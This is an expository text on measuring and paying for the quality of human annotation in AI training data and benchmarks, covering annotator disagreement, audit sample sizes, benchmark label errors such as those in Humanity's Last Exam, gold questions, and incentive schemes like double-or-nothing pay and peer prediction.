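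Annotators can disagree because their values differ, and labelling more carefully will not remove that disagreement. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera, the country's Malay and indigenous groups, and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, whereas 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A vendor could raise agreement on such questions by hiring from only one of these groups, but the labels would be no more accurate, so the buyer has to decide whose judgement it wants.

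### Why annotators prefer different replies

Preference labels leave plenty of room for such differences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of paired chatbot replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four annotators chose between the replies in each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each reply's helpfulness from one to five. Its standard release leaves out pairs with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues put them back.

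Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa, which gives large differences more weight, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, so both datasets would be unacceptable by the usual thresholds.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each dataset and listed ten causes. The table gives the main ones. The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement could have several causes.

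| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and got two replies, one of 356 words and one of 53. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One reply described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. In each case, people could reasonably prefer either reply.

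Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that matters such as length, complexity or unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of them. Their evidence convincingly shows that annotators often had reasonable grounds to disagree, but it is weaker on what the annotators were thinking, because the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and replies. An annotator who enjoys detail would leave the same label as one who skimmed both replies and picked the longer one. This matters because length was the most common cause on the list, and choosing the longer reply is also the easiest shortcut. Even the researchers often disagreed about the causes. When three of them classified 50 more examples from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58.

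Asking annotators to choose one best reply can also create disagreement. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians mark replies to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three replies and three judges per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by a majority, so choosing only one would have discarded a reply that most of the judges accepted.

That percentage has to be corrected for chance, like any other measure of agreement. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The written reasons participants gave for each judgement are better evidence, and in some of them participants defended a discarded reply on sensible local or practical grounds.

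Legitimate disagreement can still produce poor training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that early versions trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. If one annotator wants a short reply for a busy reader and another wants a full explanation for a student, their labels contradict each other unless the data records each annotator's aim. The developers found that stating the preference in advance helped to avoid this. Statistical methods for combining labels can estimate how often each annotator departs from the others, but they cannot recover unrecorded reasons for the disagreement.

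### Asking the same person twice

Giving annotators the same item again some weeks later can help show why they disagreed. *Consistency is Key* (2023) compares how often annotators agree with each other with how often they agree with their own earlier labels. If two annotators disagree but both repeat their answers, they probably hold different views. If they change their answers, the item is more likely to be ambiguous or difficult.

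Many annotators may score inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how often one annotator scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, the median annotator did this for more than half of their similar pairs. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Similar prompts aren't identical, so there may be good reasons for some of these differences, but the differences are too common to blame on a few careless people.

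Consistency has the same weakness as agreement, however. An annotator who always picks the longer reply will pick it again next month.

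## Auditing labels: how much checking is enough

Labels can be wrong even when annotators agree with one another and with their own earlier answers, so buyers also recheck some of the work. Rechecking all of it would mean paying for it twice, so they check a random sample of each batch, called an audit sample, and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result.

Imagine that the vendor supplying the 50,000 comparisons delivers them in batches of 5,000 and promises that at most 5% of the labels will be wrong. An auditor who never makes a mistake rechecks 100 comparisons from each batch, and the buyer accepts the batch if five or fewer are wrong. If *e* is the share of wrong labels in the batch, the chance that it passes is

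$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{100}{k}\, e^k (1-e)^{100-k}$$

A batch with 10% errors, twice the promised limit, passes about 6% of the time. A batch with exactly 5% errors fails about 38% of the time, although the vendor has kept its promise. For its batches to pass 95% of the time, the vendor would need to cut its error rate to about 2.6%.

### Larger samples and looser limits

Checking more comparisons makes both mistakes rarer only if the buyer also changes the number of errors it will accept.

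| Comparisons checked | Errors allowed | Batch with 5% errors fails | Batch with 10% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 38% | 6% |
| 500 | 25 | 45% | Under 0.01% |
| 100 | 7 | 13% | 21% |
| 200 | 14 | 8% | 9% |
| 500 | 35 | 2% | 1% |

With 500 checks and a limit of 5%, the buyer almost never accepts the bad batch, but rejects the batch that just meets the promise even more often than with 100 checks. That batch's error rate is exactly 5%, so even a large sample will show a rate above the limit nearly half the time. Raising the limit to 7% allows for this chance variation. It works well with 500 checks but is too lenient with 100, when a fifth of the bad batches get through.

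The precision of an audit depends almost entirely on how many items the auditor checks, so 500 checks are about as informative for a batch of 50,000 as for one of 5,000. This makes large orders of simple labels cheap to audit. At $1.80 a check, the reviewer's rate in the earlier example, 500 checks cost $900 on a batch for which the buyer pays $30,000. Expert work can be much more expensive to audit. If a lawyer charging $100 an hour needs an hour to check a rubric, 500 checks cost $50,000.

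Published datasets often rely on smaller samples. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, including 298 whose data people had labelled or written. One researcher rated the quality control in these papers, judging about 70% good or excellent and 30% subpar, usually because the paper described little or no checking. The papers came from leading conferences, so quality control may be worse for datasets in general.

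Only 18% of the papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed reported an error rate, based on a median sample of 200 items. None justified its sample size statistically, and many used what the researchers call "pretty numbers", such as 100 or 200. If an auditor finds ten errors in 200 items, the true rate could plausibly be between 2.4% and 9%. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. When the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 456 gives a margin of about two percentage points either way.

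Klie and colleagues illustrate the danger of small samples with TACRED, a dataset that labels how the people and organisations in a sentence are related. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later checked the whole dataset and reported an error rate of 23.9%.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. Finding 20 errors in 300 items is consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%. If 23.9% of the labels had been wrong, a random sample of 300 would have contained about 72 errors. Either the sample wasn't random or, more likely, the two teams counted different things as errors. Checking 3,000 items by the first team's standard would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have been low.

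### When the auditor is wrong

Real auditors make mistakes too. Say that each comparison has one right answer and that the auditor finds it 95% of the time, whether or not the annotator did. In a batch with 5% errors, the auditor will dispute most of the wrong labels and a few of the right ones:

$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

Suppose a vendor promises that no more than 5% of its labels are wrong, and the auditor misjudges 5% of the labels they check. In a batch with exactly 5% errors, half of the auditor's disputes will be the auditor's own mistakes. If the buyer counts every dispute as an error and allows five in a sample of 100, that batch will fail 92% of the time, even though it meets the promise. A batch with no errors will fail 38% of the time.

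The buyer can correct for this if it knows how accurate the auditor is. If *d* is the share of labels the auditor disputes and *a* is the auditor's accuracy, the estimated error rate is

$$e = \frac{d - (1 - a)}{2a - 1}$$

With *d* at 9.5% and *a* at 95%, this gives the correct error rate of 5%. But a buyer who believes the auditor is 97% accurate will estimate 6.9%, and one who believes 92% will estimate 1.8%. A larger sample won't reveal which accuracy figure is right. The correction also assumes that the auditor and the annotator make mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes because they use the same shortcut, the estimated error rate will be too low.

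A second auditor can help without rechecking the whole sample. In the batch with 5% errors, the first auditor disputes nine or ten comparisons out of 100. If a second auditor, equally accurate and working independently, checks only those, the two will jointly reject 4.75% of the labels, close to the true 5%. This adds about 10% to the number of checks. The second auditor won't catch errors that the first approved, and two auditors are more likely to make the same mistake on a hard item than on an easy one.

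Auditors paid by the item have the same reason to hurry as annotators. They may find it even easier to cut corners, because approving a label takes one click, while rejecting it often means writing an explanation. An otherwise perfect auditor who reads every second comparison and approves the rest will find only half the errors. A batch with 10% errors then looks like one with 5%, and passes the original test 62% of the time instead of 6%. Audits can be as rushed as the work they check. Google's contractors had as little as three minutes to audit some of Bard's answers.

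The buyer could add known errors to the auditor's queue and count how many the auditor catches. But the buyer must know that these labels are wrong, and many preference labels have no right answer to compare them with.

### Comparing an annotator with an expert

*How Humans Help LLMs* examines how many checks a company needs to tell a careful annotator from a careless one when reasonable people prefer different replies. In its model, an annotator judges each pair of replies carefully with probability *η*, the Greek letter eta, and otherwise flips a coin. When she is careful, she prefers reply *A* with probability *p*, the share of people who would prefer it. An expert judging the same pair prefers *A* with probability *p*<sub>e</sub>. The chance that the annotator and the expert agree is

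$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If *p* is one half, the last part of the formula is zero, and they agree half the time however careful she is. Careful annotators split evenly on such a pair, just as they would if they chose at random.

The table applies the formula to two annotators, one who is always careful and one who is careful 80% of the time, and assumes that the expert's preferences match the public's. The last column gives roughly how many checks would keep the risk of wrongly failing the first annotator and the risk of wrongly passing the second at 5% each.

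| Careful people who prefer the more popular reply | Agreement with expert, always careful | Agreement with expert, careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 4,100 |
| 60% | 52.0% | 51.6% | 170,000 |

These numbers are so high partly because the expert's answer is itself only one opinion. The paper therefore also considers an ideal test that knows the true value of *p* for every pair. After *n* checks, the two risks must still add up to at least

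$$\frac{1}{2}\, e^{-nD}$$

where *D* measures how different careful and careless labels look on a typical pair. When most pairs are nearly even, *D* is small and the risks fall slowly.

The researchers calculated this limit for four preference datasets, estimating *p* from recorded preferences or a preference model's predictions. On three of them, PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, even the ideal test needed roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator to reduce the risks to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because one reply was usually clearly better. A real expert would need more checks than the ideal test on all four.

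The paper concludes that weekly monitoring of an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would mean checking a few hundred of them. A company that could afford that could have the experts do the annotation instead, but it would then have to work out how to assess the experts. This objection is strongest when the company wants to judge each annotator every week. It could combine an annotator's checks over two months, but it would then keep a careless annotator for longer. A buyer that only wants to judge a batch as a whole can also spread its checks across all the annotators, though checking close pairs will be no more informative about the batch than about one person.

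### Showing the same pair twice

The alternative that the paper proposes is to give an annotator some of the same pairs again and count how often she repeats her answer. A careful annotator may still change her mind. In the model, her second answer on a share *δ* of the pairs is no better than a coin flip, so she contradicts herself half that often. The chance that her two answers match is

$$P(\text{same answer}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1 - \delta)}{2}$$

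If *δ* is 10%, an annotator who is always careful gives the same answer to 95% of repeated pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time does so for 86%. About 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart with the same 5% risks as in the table. The method needs no expert, and it works even if the public is split on those pairs, because it compares each annotator only with herself. At $3 a comparison, 110 repeated pairs cost $330.

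The saving depends on *δ* being small and known. Repeats work well on pairs where people have firm but different preferences, and less well on pairs that most people find hard to judge. The inconsistent scores in the PRISM data suggest that hard pairs are common. If *δ* is really 30% and the company assumes 10%, it will conclude that a perfectly careful annotator is careful only 78% of the time.

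Repeats test consistency, so they miss an annotator who always picks the longer reply. With *δ* at 10%, the formula puts her carefulness at 111%. Swapping the order of the replies would expose someone who always clicks on the first one, but it wouldn't expose her, because she would still pick the longer reply. Repeats are therefore good for finding annotators who guess, but finding those who follow a bad rule takes an expert or pairs with known answers.

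### Letting a model choose what to check

Auditing a finished dataset at random wastes most of the auditor's time if nearly all the labels are right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) narrowed the search in ten widely used datasets by using models to predict the label of each item without having trained on it. They flagged the items where the prediction strongly conflicted with the existing label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in two very large datasets, where workers reviewed only a random sample of the flagged items. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

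By this measure, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The workers rejected 51% of the labels that the models had flagged. The table shows five of the datasets, including the number of rejected labels for which most workers chose the model's alternative.

| Dataset | Flagged items checked | Labels rejected | Majority chose the model's label | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
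| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 10 | 0.15% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 173 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 318 | 5.9% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 1,047 | 10.1% |

Northcutt and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because nobody checked the items that the models didn't flag. The unchecked items could include many errors that follow a pattern, because a model that has learned the pattern won't flag them.

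But the estimate includes labels that may not be wrong. For 552 of the 725 rejected labels in the film reviews, no answer won a majority of the workers. Some of those reviews were probably mixed and could reasonably be called either positive or negative. Counting only cases where a majority chose the other label would lower the error rate for the film reviews from 2.9% to 0.7%. In ImageNet, 597 of the rejected labels were for photographs in which most workers saw both the original category and the one the model suggested.

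Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models gave the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The researchers estimate that if mislabelled images made up another 6% of ImageNet, the small model ResNet-18 would score higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A developer who chose between them using the original labels would pick the worse model.

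### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI produced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They collected the questions from academics and other experts around the world, offering $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, as well as co-authorship of the paper. Expert reviewers saw a question only after several leading AI models had failed to answer it correctly. Each review took about three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five.

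The contest rewarded questions that models got wrong, so a writer could be rewarded for a mistake in the answer, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. For example, if writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models solve 90% of the sound ones, then 95 sound questions remain along with all 50 flawed ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 34% before any reviewer sees the questions. A reviewer with five minutes can spot a badly worded question, but often can't redo a calculation that took its author a day.

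At two hours a question and $100 an hour, properly checking all 2,500 answers once would have cost $500,000, the same as the whole prize fund.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in "Humanity's Last Exam". The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

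The organisers' own audits produced lower figures. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the exam, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one expert's dissent is enough to count an answer as wrong. Much of the gap between the organisers' figures and FutureHouse's could therefore come from how each decided that an answer was wrong. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible answers to 16 of 99 questions. Its researchers had picked those questions for a different study, on how well AI monitors judge physical reasoning, so they are not a random sample.

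Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the entire exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. Two independent teams proposed corrections for questions the researchers thought they could repair. The researchers kept 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

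The 73% figure overstates how much of the exam was faulty, because many of the revisions corrected only the written explanation, which is not scored. Some of the corrected answers are also debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One exam question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer, "always", is correct in theory, but an engineer who had measured the acceptance rate might prefer the original.

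The revisions raised scores substantially. On questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. Across all the text-only questions, it went from 33% to 43%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 40% to 48%. The errors had made all seven models with published scores look weaker, but correcting them left the models in the same order, apart from two that had been tied. Some of the improvement may have come from the revision method, because AI models helped identify faulty answers and suggest repairs, and a model is likely to do well on answers that similar models helped choose.

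The 689 uncertain questions make up 28% of the exam. Zhai and colleagues could not settle them because experts disagreed, a question left out an assumption, or nobody on the project had the right expertise. They published these questions separately, each with a note of the expertise needed to resolve it.

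## Paying for measured quality

An audit finds a batch of careless work only after the annotators have finished it. A vendor can try to prevent such work by scoring each annotator's quality during the job and paying more for good scores. To do this, the vendor needs a score it can afford to produce and a rule for converting scores into pay.

### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer that the vendor mixes into the ordinary work. The vendor might hide five among every 100 comparisons and score each annotator by the share she gets right. It can then pay a bonus for high scores or stop offering work to annotators with low scores.

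A gold question can cost more than a review. In the earlier example, the vendor spends $3 on a gold comparison, which yields no new data, and $1.80 on a reviewer's check. But the vendor has to settle a gold question's answer only once, can reuse it for hundreds of annotators, and gets each score immediately.

An expert can supply the gold answers, or the vendor can run a pilot and keep the items on which nearly everyone agreed. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested annotators on Prolific with four labelled quotations that had very high agreement in a pilot round. A pilot is cheap, but if its participants shared a shortcut, later annotators will score well for taking it too.

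*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a good gold question. Its answer must be certain, because ambiguous questions can't separate careful annotators from careless ones. It must also look like the ordinary items, because annotators who recognise gold questions can take care over only those.

A test with only a few gold questions is very noisy. With two yes-or-no gold questions, someone who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, while someone who is right 95% of the time misses at least one about 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

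### Letting a reward model pick the questions

Preference datasets contain many close calls, so Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find the clear ones. From the two replies' scores, the model estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that people prefer the first reply, and the researchers calculate its certainty:

$$c = 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Certainty is 0 for a toss-up and 1 when the model has no doubt. The pairs with the highest certainty become gold questions.

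Liu and colleagues checked this method on six preference datasets. The model's choice matched the recorded one more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets, among the 10% of pairs with the highest certainty. Two other reward models gave similar results. But 90% is too low for questions that decide someone's pay. Even if only one gold answer in 20 were wrong, a perfect annotator answering 20 gold questions would have a 64% chance of being marked wrong at least once. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could filter the model's candidates.

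Another problem with the method is that gold questions should resemble the rest of the work, and the pairs it selects have the same format but are unusually easy. An annotator could get them right at a glance and still rush the close pairs, where reading matters most. If the reward model is biased towards long replies, some of its highest-confidence pairs will be ones where the longer reply wins. An annotator who always picks the longer reply will then score well unless the vendor adds gold questions with a shorter correct reply.

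### A test with 90 annotators

Liu and colleagues tested their gold questions on 90 Prolific annotators, who each chose the safer reply in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 annotators, the gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs that the reward model had picked. The other 45 saw the same two pairs labeled as attention checks, with instructions on which reply to select, a method common in survey research.

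The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the more accurate annotators from the less accurate ones better than the instructed checks did, with a gap of 11.1 points compared with 7.0. The advantage is plausible, since following an instruction requires less thought than judging two replies, but it is small. On seven pairs, the gaps equal about four fifths of a pair and half a pair. With 45 people in each group, the difference between the gaps could easily be chance.

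The experiment can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because both groups could earn the same one. Testing that would require a third group on flat pay. The seven scored pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the results don't show how well either kind of question predicts accuracy on pairs with less clear answers.

### From a score to a payment

*How Humans Help LLMs*, which treats an annotator as careful on a share *η* of her items, also works out how a company should turn a score into pay. Its model has four steps:

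1. The company offers a contract that states the base pay and how any extra pay depends on the score.
2. The annotator chooses *η*. More care takes more effort, and each further improvement takes at least as much effort as the last.
3. The company checks *n* items. Each is more likely to pass if she is careful, but luck also affects the score.
4. The company pays her according to the contract.

If *w* is her pay, the two sides' benefits are

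$$\text{annotator: } G(w) - E(\eta) \qquad\qquad \text{company: } \mu(\eta) - w$$

Here *G* is how much she values the money, *E* is how much she minds the effort and *μ* is what the quality is worth to the company. She takes the job only if it is at least as good as her alternatives. The company knows how she will respond to each contract, so it chooses the one that benefits it most.

The company cannot observe *η* directly, so it pays for a score that depends partly on luck. A risk-averse annotator will want higher average pay to accept that uncertainty, which leaves the company worse off than if it could pay for *η* itself. The paper calls this difference a gap and calculates how quickly it shrinks as the company checks more items.

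### Why annotators drift towards the pass mark

Suppose the company pays a $100 bonus to anyone who gets at least 80% of the checked items right. Alternatively, it could use a linear contract that pays $1 for each percentage point of the score. The table shows the extra pay an annotator can expect at different levels of accuracy.

| Her true accuracy | Pass-or-fail, 20 checks | Pass-or-fail, 100 checks | Pass-or-fail, 500 checks | Linear, any number of checks |
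|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $100 | $100 | $100 | $95 |
| 90% | $96 | $100 | $100 | $90 |
| 85% | $83 | $93 | $100 | $85 |
| 80% | $63 | $56 | $53 | $80 |
| 75% | $41 | $15 | Under $1 | $75 |

With 20 checks, an annotator who lets her accuracy slip from 95% to 85% loses about $17 in expected bonus. With 100 checks she loses $7, and with 500 about ten cents. More checking makes it safer to aim just above the pass mark, so she has less reason to do better than that. Under the linear contract, the same slip costs her $10 however many checks there are.

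The company can raise the mark, but she will then settle just above the new one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, which shares four researchers with *How Humans Help LLMs*, works through a simple version in which the score follows a bell curve. If *θ* is the quality she chooses, *τ* the pass mark and *B* the bonus, a little more quality raises her expected bonus at the rate

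$$\frac{B\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-n(\theta - \tau)^2/2}$$

The annotator improves her work until further improvement is no longer worth the extra effort. When *n* is large, she stops roughly $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ above the bonus threshold. This safety margin shrinks as checking becomes more precise, and her chance of missing the bonus falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$.

The company's shortfall under a pass-or-fail bonus shrinks at this same slow rate, because the company has to compensate the annotator for the risk of getting nothing. Under a linear contract, luck changes her pay only slightly rather than by the whole bonus, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of checks. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 cuts the linear shortfall to a quarter, but the pass-or-fail shortfall only to about 44%.

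*How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no contract can beat the 1/*n* rate. But the rate describes only how fast the shortfall shrinks, not its initial size, so a vendor with 20 gold questions can't choose a contract from this result alone. Liu and colleagues also see an advantage in pass-or-fail pay because it gives the company firmer control over the minimum quality.

The drift depends on the annotator being able to adjust her effort finely. If she could choose only between 95% and 75% accuracy, then with 500 checks she would almost certainly get the bonus at 95% and miss it at 75%. Careful work would carry hardly any risk, and the shortfall would shrink exponentially, as Frick and colleagues found earlier. Real annotators can skim one reply in ten, or one in five, so fine adjustment seems the better assumption.

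The paper tests its rates only in simulations, but proofreading experiments by Ho and colleagues offer some support, since workers did worse when they knew exactly how many mistakes they had to find to earn the bonus. Annotators can aim just above the pass mark only if they know it. Hiding it might therefore improve quality, although annotators could reasonably object to a bonus with secret terms.

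### Testing the assumptions

The company needs to know how burdensome the annotator finds careful work. Suppose the burden rises with the square of *η*, the share of items she labels carefully, and the company sets a linear contract that should lead her to be careful on 80% of items. If the burden is really 25% greater than the company assumed, she will be careful on 64%. The burden of labelling the same item differs greatly between a tenancy lawyer and a newcomer, so one contract would give the company different quality from each.

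The model also treats the number of items as fixed, so the annotator can't earn more by finishing more of them. An annotator on a piece rate can, so at $0.50 a comment the $4 bonus didn't make careful work pay better than working faster.

The shortfall disappears if annotators are not risk-averse. An annotator who cares only about her average pay needs no extra pay for taking on risk, so the company could get the ideal result with a single check and a large enough reward. It is hard to imagine a company basing someone's weekly bonus on one check, partly because most people need a predictable income. Risk matters less to someone who does hundreds of ten-cent tasks a day, since good and bad luck soon average out.

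Quality in the model also means only attention, so the score doesn't show whether an annotator knows any tax law. This matters when a company chooses how to check work, because in the paper both contracts work better with more informative checks. Suppose careful annotators repeat 95% of their answers, and 75% of people prefer the more popular reply in each pair. By the paper's formula, a linear contract for someone careful on 80% of items would need about 26 expert checks to match one repeated pair. But an annotator who always picks the longer reply would repeat every answer and earn the highest pay.

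### Double or nothing

Both contracts give annotators a reason to answer every gold question, even when they are guessing. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a payment rule that encourages annotators to skip questions when they aren't sure.

In one example, a worker's payment starts at 10 cents, and the task contains three gold questions. Each correct answer to a gold question doubles the payment, each skipped one leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero.

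| Result on the three gold questions | Payment |
|---|---|
| Three right | 80 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 40 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 20 cents |
| All skipped | 10 cents |
| Any wrong | Nothing |

If a worker thinks her answer has a 60% chance of being right, answering multiplies her expected payment by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she should answer. At 40%, answering multiplies it by 0.8, so she should skip the question. She doesn't know which questions are gold, so the same reasoning applies to all of them.

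The buyer can set the threshold at any confidence *T*. If *M* is the maximum payment and *G* the number of gold questions, a worker with *k* right answers and no wrong ones receives

$$\text{payment} = M\,T^{\,G-k}$$

The example's 50% threshold doesn't work for a choice between two replies, because a guess is right half the time. With a threshold of 75%, the worker would start with 34 cents, and each right answer would raise the payment by a third. Someone who skipped everything would keep the 34 cents for no work. With ten gold questions instead of three, the starting sum would be less than five cents.

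Shah and Zhou prove that only this rule gives workers the right incentive to skip while paying the minimum to anyone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. This seemingly mild condition means that a worker loses the whole payment for one wrong answer. The rule also pays little for guessing. Someone who guesses on three two-option questions can expect 10 cents, compared with 40 cents if each right answer earned a third of the maximum.

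It also rewards care more strongly. Raising accuracy on the three questions from 80% to 95% increases the expected payment from 41 cents to 69, whereas paying separately for each right answer would increase it only from 64 cents to 76.

Shah and Zhou tested the double-or-nothing rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers got a fixed sum per right answer and could not skip questions, 35 were paid under the rule, and 35 were paid under a version that also asked how confident they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, for about the same total cost or less. On the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou also combined the answers of three to eleven workers by majority vote. The error rate was usually lower under the rule, often by half or more, even though skipping left fewer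 answers to combine.

The experiment changed the payment and the answer options together, so adding an "I'm not sure" button might have produced much of the effect under ordinary pay. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary. They doubt that workers fully understand a payment rule after a few short tasks, and they don't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to alter the results much.

The rule's harshness would matter more on a longer project. An annotator who answers ten gold questions and is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of earning nothing. If 5% of the buyer's gold answers are wrong, even a perfect annotator who answers three gold questions has a 14% chance of losing the whole payment. Annotators might respond by skipping difficult items, leaving the buyer with few labels where it most needed human judgement. The rule therefore suits small tasks with indisputable answers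 better than preference labels.

### Paying for agreement

When the buyer doesn't know the correct labels, it can pay annotators for agreeing with one another. But paying a fixed amount for every match also rewards annotators who label everything "safe" without reading it. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that try to reward agreement only when it carries information about the items.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, compare agreement on the same item with agreement on different ones. Suppose Ana and Ben both label item 1, Ana also labels item 2 and Ben also labels item 3. Ana's reward for item 1 is

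$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{Ana}_1 = \text{Ben}_1] - \mathbf{1}[\text{Ana}_2 = \text{Ben}_3]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. If both always answer "safe", both brackets are 1 and the reward is zero. If both flip coins, the brackets are equal on average and the expected reward is again zero. Careful annotators match more often on the same item than on different ones, so they can expect to earn something. On average, this reward equals observed agreement minus chance agreement, which is the top half of Cohen's kappa.

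Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if the reward is large enough to cover her effort, an annotator does best by being careful and honest when everyone else is. They also prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays annotators more. But they assume that each item has one of two true labels, that annotators don't collude, and that a label given without effort is unrelated to the truth.

Like kappa, the reward can be low for accurate annotators when a category is rare. Two annotators who are each 95% accurate can expect about 40 cents on the dollar when half the comments are unsafe, but less than 2 cents when 1% are. The buyer could multiply the reward, but pay would then depend more on luck. Even when labels are evenly balanced, the buyer has to find a multiple that compensates annotators for their effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest estimating it in trials with gradually increasing rewards.

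### The shortcut still pays

Peer prediction stops annotators from earning money by giving every item the same answer, but they can still earn money with a shortcut that depends on the items. In the earlier chatbot example, the longer reply is better in 60% of the pairs and comes first in 50%. Careful readers choose the better reply 85% of the time, whichever one is longer. The table shows what each annotator earns per pair when all annotators use the same strategy.

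| What everyone does | A dollar for every match | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the first reply | $1.00 | $0 |
| Flips a coin | $0.50 | $0 |
| Reads both replies | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Always chooses the longer reply | $1.00 | $0.50 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, annotators who choose by length earn twice as much as careful readers, and they work faster. A single careful reader in a group that chooses by length would earn only 7 cents a pair, because she would match the others on 57% of the pairs. Careful reading would pay off only if most of the others did it too.

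The rule also penalises differences in taste. An annotator who honestly reports preferring short replies would lose 50 cents a pair if their colleagues all preferred long ones.

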